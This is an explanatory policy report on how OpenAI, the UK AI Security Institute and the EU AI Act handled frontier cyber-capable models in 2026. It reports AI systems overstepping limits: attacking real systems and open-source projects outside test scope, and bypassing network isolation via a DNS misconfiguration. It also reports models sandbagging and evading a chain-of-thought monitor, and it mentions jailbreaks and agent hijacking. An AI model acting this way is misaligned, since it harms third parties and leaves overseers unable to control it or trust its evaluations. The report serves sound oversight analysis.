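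OpenAI also built a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

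On the same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. By then, OpenAI had already extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and to every use of Astra with tools. The thresholds stayed the same, and in September OpenAI judged Astra against the 2025 definitions. It does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by the end of November.

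On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company named Astra its first Critical model and said the safeguards were sufficient for release.

The evidence for the Critical finding came from automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that earlier exposure to the flaws may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra could not exploit the given flaw, so it recalled and used a different one. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

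Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. On the operating system, it started with an ordinary user account and gained full control.

These published examples don't cover the full definition, which requires success against many critical systems. Browsers and operating systems are good test cases because so many people depend on them, but OpenAI still had to extrapolate to other systems. It chose the stricter classification even though this put it at some disadvantage, which makes the finding more credible.

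OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI trained the public version to refuse harmful requests and added filters against misuse and monitors that could stop unauthorised actions. It initially gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

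### Whether OpenAI followed its own rules

OpenAI could release Astra if its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, but an attacker would also have to get past the filters and account monitoring.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack computers it had no permission to touch. The company gave models very difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with a tempting but forbidden target nearby. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the target in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but six days after the release OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations, adding that the lack of observed failures did not show reliability in other settings.

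It is harder to say whether OpenAI met the requirements for development. The company was supposed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls for a Critical model, but it never completely stopped work on Astra. OpenAI could defend this in two ways.

OpenAI would have a weak defence if it argued that until 1 September it only suspected that Astra was Critical. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, records that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

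The better defence is that OpenAI specified the necessary controls almost immediately, since it announced stricter ones together with its suspicion on 7 August. On that reading, the required halt ended within hours. This may satisfy the wording of the halt clause, but the clause requires little, because OpenAI could end the halt by writing a standard that no outsider had to approve. A separate rule required adequate safeguards during development, but OpenAI also judged whether they were adequate.

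Under the framework, OpenAI was also expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It apparently did not, though 16 months passed between the framework's publication and the first warning about Astra. Critics had seen the gap early on. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. The closest thing to a standard in *Path to Astra* is a pair of aims, neither of them quantified: safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using the model for the most serious attacks, and they must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

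By the time OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, it had already restarted the large training run and was ready to approve the release, so the confirmation delayed neither. The pauses all came earlier, in response to the July attack and the company's suspicion about Astra. This is good evidence for a precautionary trigger, because a rule that applied only after confirmation would have come too late to affect those weeks of training.

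The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI uses for legal compliance, also has no explicit requirement to halt development if a model's risk is unacceptable. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high, and may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable. The framework has a lower bar for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and its top tier for cyberattacks uses almost the same words as Critical. OpenAI's strictest promise about training is therefore in its voluntary policy.

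### Who could check

OpenAI had several outside groups test Astra, though it was not required to. The security company Irregular tested the model's hacking ability, and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio examined versions with and without safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute also took part but could not complete all its planned work. The framework gave none of these groups a say in the release.

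Outsiders could check the capability finding better than they could check the safeguards. OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who could check whether the flaws were real. Once the model was public, anyone could also look for jailbreaks. But outsiders could see little of how OpenAI isolated its research computers or of its basis for restarting the large training run.

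OpenAI's own testers faced another difficulty, because Astra was better than Sol at hiding what it was doing. When they told Astra to sandbag (deliberately do badly) on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

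Astra sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, when testers told it to. When they mentioned only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it did not try to hide the sandbagging. Even so, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. This does not affect the Critical finding, since underperforming can't make a model look more capable than it is. But it weakens OpenAI's findings that Astra fell short of Critical in biology and chemistry and of High in self-improvement, because those findings assume that the model was trying.

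OpenAI corrects for refusals, which can make a model look less capable than it is. On a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. After this adjustment, Astra scored above the thresholds on three of the four biological tests for the High level, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

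### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI dropped the public release it had planned for October.

This kind of behaviour has no threshold in the Preparedness Framework and matters only when OpenAI assesses its safeguards. OpenAI has to show that a model with High or Critical capability will not cause severe harm on its own. It can rely on one or more of these claims: the model cannot act autonomously, it applies human values consistently, it follows instructions, people and monitors can stop it, or it lacks the access it would need. Evidence that Astra respected restrictions had supported its release, but the equivalent evidence for GPT-6.1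 was bad.

Even then, the framework did not automatically rule out a release, because OpenAI could have relied on monitoring or restricted access instead. But there were now reasons to doubt both. Astra had shown it could evade some monitors when told to, and on 20 September another safeguard failed. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news article, reports that a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, to bypass network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

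If GPT-6.1 was at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, a rule based on capability alone would have treated the two models alike. OpenAI released Astra and held back GPT-6.1 because they behaved differently. It also continued to find new uses for Astra, and on 29 September it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and public release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI now uses safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The Control Room makes a pause easier to carry out, but someone at OpenAI still has to order it.

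At the end of November, OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. OpenAI argued for common standards partly because its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Similar worries had led Anthropic to drop its general promise to pause, but OpenAI asked its rivals to accept the same limits.

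The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Such a general measure could trigger safeguards before anyone had proved a particular danger, and it might be easier to compare across companies than private hacking tests. But it would not show whether a model could break into a hospital's network, so developers would still need dangerous-capability evaluations.

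OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Under the proposed rule, a developer would have to show that its monitoring was good enough before building a more powerful model.

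## The UK AI Security Institute, which can test but not require

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023 to examine frontier models, often before their release. Anthropic and OpenAI also test their own models and decide for themselves what to do about the results, but the institute has no commercial stake in what it finds. It cannot approve a model, ban one or order a developer to change it.

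The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026 records that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, reached access agreements with the major developers and grown to over 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026). Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for the equivalent American agency. But Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no British regulator has the power to test AI systems before release or to block one that poses unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

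### What happens to a finding

A developer gives the institute access to a model under a voluntary agreement. The institute tests the model, reports privately to the developer and recommends mitigations. The developer then chooses whether to fix the problem, add another protection or release the model as it is. The institute can check a fix only if the developer gives it access to the repaired version.

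Some of the findings become public, either in the developer's system card or in the institute's own reports, which may appear weeks after the release. Mint reports that the institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how much remains private.

| Question | The institute's position |
|---|---|
| What triggers a response? | Nothing fixed in advance; British law sets no risk thresholds for frontier models |
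| Who decides? | The developer |
| What must follow? | Nothing; the institute can only recommend mitigations |
| By when? | No deadline, and the developer chooses the release date |
| Who checks? | The institute, if the developer lets it test again |
| What exceptions exist? | None needed, because there is no duty to escape |

### What developers have fixed

Developers act on some of these reports. In a written answer in March 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the institute had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic addressed before release (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites DSIT's annual report as saying that tests before deployment found "dozens" of vulnerabilities.

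Neither figure is very informative. A count doesn't show how serious the flaws were, how many the developers left alone, or whether their repairs worked. Both statements also came originally from the department that runs the institute.

OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that its work with the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, has strengthened its safeguards, partly through joint attempts to break its protections against biological misuse and quick repairs of related flaws. The most detailed example involves CAISI, which found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and took control of the agent's session in about half of its attempts. A company would want to know about such a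 flaw whether or not the law required a repair.

There is also some evidence that safeguards have improved generally. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next, an increase of about 40-fold. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Companies had their own reasons to strengthen safeguards, so the institute can't take credit for all of the improvement.

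Voluntary testing probably works best for flaws like these, which a developer can fix fairly cheaply and would be embarrassed to leave in place. It works less well when the finding might delay a launch or when the developer's own tests contradict it.

### The Astra finding

The institute's best-known result came from an accident in its own tests. In July 2026 it gave models live internet access during a cyber evaluation, and some of them went beyond the simulated network they had permission to attack. The institute found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including the most serious, an attempted attack on real people unconnected to the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI pointed out that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use the internet, and the institute accepted that this may have contributed.

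The institute tightened its security, began monitoring its evaluations and built a new test for this behaviour. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes the test. The institute gave models difficult hacking challenges inside a full simulation and recorded whether they attacked open-source software projects that had no part in the challenge. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they depend on. The test therefore measured what a model would do unasked, as well as what it was able to do.

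The institute tested Astra before its public release, with its cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an unrequested attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. The institute then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

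The 29.2% does not estimate how often the public version of Astra attacks strangers, because many of these attempts should fail with the filters on. Astra may also have noticed that the environment was simulated and treated the attack as part of the exercise. The institute considered this the main limitation of the test but still found the behaviour concerning, partly because models had already done similar things to real targets.

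OpenAI's own tests had ranked Astra and Sol the other way round, since only Sol had gone after the forbidden target in the company's simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from another OpenAI test, a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which monitors raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. The institute's results and OpenAI's could both be right, because a model may respect limits during routine work and ignore them when stuck on a very hard problem. Under the British arrangement, it was up to OpenAI to decide how much the institute's result should count against a release.

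OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its filters on. According to Socket, the institute's finding appeared in the system card but not in the launch announcement. The institute published its own account on 28 September, advising that isolation and monitoring might be needed as well as the standard safeguards. OpenAI was already extending its monitoring for other reasons, and it does not appear to have announced any change to Astra because of this finding. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because of evidence from its own internal tests.

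*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the institute's follow-up to the July incident, describes a larger evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios.

### Advice for the possible victims

On 1 December the institute published a more alarming result about what the models can do. Its hardest test, called Zero Energy, simulates the well-protected network of a company doing sensitive research, with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which the gang in the ransom example could easily afford.

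The institute cautioned that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that there were no human defenders, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish news report, the company responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards.

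The institute had briefed the Prime Minister before it published. The practical response was advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, to organisations that might be attacked. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC recommended that they disconnect systems that don't need the internet, repair vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and take old systems offline if they can't maintain them.

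This advice is sensible, and would have been even if OpenAI had withheld the model, because the institute finds that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by only four to seven months. But it puts the work on hospitals and small councils, which did not build the model and may not have the staff to fix anything within hours, while OpenAI had no legal duty to do anything.

### When access depends on goodwill

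The institute can't report on a model it can't access. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before launch, although American bodies had access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of the Commons business committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

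Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold further models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request covered models launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. An American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies".

Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The Indian Express quotes Narayan as cautioning that anyone reliant on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

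The models were already on sale when the 17-day gap began. A developer can fix a product after launch, but attackers may have used it by then, and the developer has missed the easiest time to delay release. The September dispute also shows that a company's cooperation is not enough, because its own government may object.

### Whether testing should be voluntary

Ministers have defended the arrangement by citing the access it provides. In August Narayan called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique" and said only the United States shared it. According to ITPro's *Reports*, he would consider compulsory testing if it became necessary, but did not want to obsess over the mechanism.

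A further advantage is that a company can show an unfinished model to researchers who have no power to punish it, and may volunteer weaknesses that it would hide from a regulator. If every report could stop a launch, lawyers would probably sit in on the tests and the company would share only what the law required. The institute also needs unusual cooperation, such as access to versions of a model with the filters off, which a reluctant developer could supply late or in poor working order.

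The opposing argument is that candour achieves little if the developer can ignore what the tests find. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The Astra result is close to the last of these. OpenAI did not hide the institute's finding, and its reliance on filters may well have been reasonable, but nobody outside the company could require it to show that the filters were enough.

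The record supports voluntary testing as a way to find and fix flaws. There is much less evidence that it can restrain a company that wants to go ahead, and the events of September weaken even the argument based on access.

### Proposals for legislation

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." A LabourList contributor complained in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the government had not introduced a bill more than a year later.

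Mediafax's Romanian report *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* describes an early, narrow UK bill that would have required companies to submit models to the institute for testing. The government postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. The bill would have addressed the access problem, but a duty to submit models would not by itself have required companies to fix what the tests revealed.

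In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an independent oversight body with the power to impose sanctions. Its chair, Alex Sobel, has separately introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, though the bill is unlikely to get far without government backing, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

The business committee's plan comes closest to a mitigation duty. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator could order outside checks of developers' safety claims and halt training or tests that it considered too risky. It could also hold back or ban a release, and shut down a service if nobody could control the risks. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical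 evidence.

Keeping the regulator separate from the institute would preserve some but not all of the present candour. Companies would still deal with researchers during testing, but they would have a reason to be careful about what they share if they knew the institute's evidence might reach a regulator with the power to stop a release.

British powers would also have limited reach because, as the committee notes, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if the White House again asked a company not to share its model, the company would have to delay its British launch or defy one of the two governments. For an open-weight model, a ban on British services would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

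On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he cited a letter from the institute warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage the risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that in the meantime he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, which they can decline.

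## The European Union's duty to assess and mitigate

Unlike Britain, the European Union legally requires companies that supply the most capable AI models to assess and reduce severe risks. This duty, set out in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The companies decide, at least at first, how much risk is acceptable.

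### What the Act requires

The duty falls on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A provider is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. RGPD's *Article 55* requires providers to test these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to find weaknesses), and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". They must also report serious incidents. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

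Because the duty covers possible risks, a provider can't wait for proof that someone will misuse its model. But Article 55 doesn't prescribe particular safeguards or specify how far the risk must fall.

Under the Act's definition, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses and products that use the model. One gang's attack on one company would probably not meet this definition, but the risk from a model that let hundreds of gangs attack hospitals across Europe probably would.

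According to the law firm Steptoe, a model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10^25 calculations (floating point operations), so a provider can't avoid the duty by testing its model badly. Publishing the model's weights doesn't avoid it either, because the exemption for openly licensed models in the European Commission's *Article 53* doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

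The duty's reach before release is less clear. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development. A company that sells a model in Europe must therefore probably address the risks from developing it, but a model that is never released may fall outside the Act. That would be a serious gap, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during tests.

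### From a test result to a decision

In July 2025 the Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Independent experts drafted the Code, which turns Article 55 into a procedure that signatories must complete at least once before putting a model on the market. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) caution in the Code that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

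A signatory first identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the Code requires Anthropic, as a signatory, to have one.

The company then analyses each risk by describing how the harm could occur, evaluating the model, and estimating the harm's probability and severity. The evaluation must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as likely attackers could, and must reduce the chance that the model hides them. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

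The company then compares the risk with its acceptance criteria, which are its own rules for deciding whether a risk is tolerable. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company describes in advance which safeguards each tier would need. It must also include a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something, the model may improve, or attackers may get past the safeguards.

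In the last step, signatories decide whether to go ahead. They promise to proceed with development, release or use only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If the risks are too high, or can be expected to become so soon, signatories must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. Where necessary, they must also hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

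The company explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include the reasons the risk is acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so the AI Office gets both results, which outsiders have often lacked.

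### A model that crosses a cyber tier

Suppose the developer in the ransom example signs the Code and sets three cyber tiers. A tier 1 model helps beginners with simple attacks. A tier 2 model can run most of an attack on an ordinary company, which the developer takes to mean solving at least 42 of its 50 challenges after elicitation. A tier 3 model can break into well-protected critical systems without help. The developer allows a margin of four challenges for errors in its testing, so it treats any model that solves 38 or more as tier 2.

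The new model solves 40. Without the margin it would have stayed in tier 1, but with the margin it needs tier 2 safeguards. The developer trains it to refuse requests for attack code and adds a filter, and testers get past both in two hours. The developer judges the remaining risk unacceptable, so it may not release the model yet.

The developer strengthens the filter, limits the most capable version to vetted security firms, and assesses the model again. This time the testers find no reliable way to bypass the filter in three weeks. The developer judges the risk acceptable, releases the model and sends its report to the AI Office. The same reasoning would not apply to an open-weight release.

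Suppose a second developer has an identical model but sets tier 2 at 46 challenges, with a margin of two. Its model scores 40, below the cut-off of 44, and so needs no new safeguards. Both developers have followed the same steps. The second would have to defend its figures, and the Commission could reject them, but the Code contains no number to judge them against.

### How much the provider decides

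Providers have the most discretion in setting the tiers, and the timetable gives them more. A signatory may confirm its framework, which contains its criteria, as late as two weeks before release, when it may already know the model's scores. It can also revise the framework later if it records how and why.

The provider also judges its own residual risk. The Code requires it to test safeguards against determined attackers, but doesn't specify how many hours of failed jailbreaking would be enough. The provider can do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the comparison, as long as there is no other reason to think it unsafe.

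Even so, the Code is firmer than the company policies in one important way, because it has no general exception for a developer whose rivals are careless. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause in February 2026, largely because of competition, but Arab48 still listed it among the Code's signatories in October. Anthropic therefore remains committed to going ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Code doesn't expressly forbid a company from writing its rivals' conduct into its acceptance criteria, but the company would have to explain to the AI Office why the resulting risk was tolerable.

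A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the duty to assess and mitigate, but under Article 55 it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and complained that other requirements, particularly on copyright, would harm innovation.

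Kaplan's complaint about the Code's detail has some basis. Article 55 is a few paragraphs long, while the Code specifies even how many random samples of test output a report should include. But refusing to sign is a poor way to escape legal uncertainty, because Meta gave up a published method of showing compliance and the Act doesn't describe an adequate alternative.

### Access for outside evaluators

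The Code gives outside evaluators more protection than the company policies do. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

Before release, signatories also need outside evaluators who are financially and operationally independent of the company. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, but companies have often allowed much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the British institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

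A company may go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it searches early and finds none, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Charnock and colleagues object instead that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. They distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers, with little information about how it works. The middle level adds some of the model's internal data, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At the highest, evaluators can inspect the model fully and retrain it to see what it can do without its safeguards.

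Evaluators with deeper access are less likely to miss a dangerous capability or report one that isn't there. But deeper access also takes up the company's staff time and could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. Charnock and colleagues would reserve the highest level of access for cases such as large jumps in capability or releases that depend on the evaluation results. Under a mitigation duty, releases of frontier models will often depend on those results, so their argument implies that companies should grant the highest level more often than they do now.

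Outside evaluators can't block a release. The provider makes that decision and has to explain whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced it.

### What the Commission can do

A provider doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. It must give the Office its Model Report by the time of release, unredacted except where national security laws require otherwise. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days after release. The public may therefore be using a model before any official has read the complete case for its safety.

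Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request documents and other information needed to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can use independent experts and request access to the model and its source code.

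Article 93 gives the European Commission its strongest powers. The Commission may request that a provider mitigate a risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request mitigation, but not before it can request the model's removal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect good evidence for removal as well.

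The Commission can discuss a problem with the provider before making a request. If the provider offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The provider could not then withdraw the offer as easily as it can amend its own policy.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, along with the power to fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Recalling an open-weight model would achieve little.

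| Question | Article 55 and the Commission's powers | What the Code adds for signatories |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response? | A possible systemic risk | A risk above the provider's own criteria, with a safety margin, or one likely to exceed them soon |
| Who decides? | The provider first; the Commission can evaluate the model and intervene | The provider, after considering any outside evaluations |
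| What must follow? | Mitigation, with no particular measure specified | Safeguards until the risk is acceptable; otherwise no further development, release or use |
| By when? | No deadline for mitigation in Article 55 | A full assessment before release, and further assessments if the risk changes |
| Who checks? | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Independent evaluators as well, with some exceptions |
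| What exceptions exist? | Research and prototypes before market release | Less work for models similar to safe ones; no security duty for models weaker than an open-weight model; simpler rules for small firms |

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office began by requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

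Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. The other concerned safety, including protection of the models, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them.

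On 11 September, after the agents' attacks on other companies, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly told providers to "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes him as adding that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. He did not announce action against any particular model.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch. Her position goes further than the Code, under which a company may sell such a model if its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI justified releasing GPT-6 Astra on the same grounds.

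By October the Commission was reviewing the replies and had established no breach. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents, asking how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

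Signatories to the Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. A short deadline is of little use if a company doesn't know what its agents are doing, and Virkkunen suggested that this was sometimes the problem. She also told ECO that investigations could follow.

As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation of its own, a request for mitigation, a withdrawal or a fine under these powers. So far it has used them to obtain information. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and companies may have strengthened their safeguards because they expected scrutiny, but there is no public case yet of the Commission making a provider reduce a risk.

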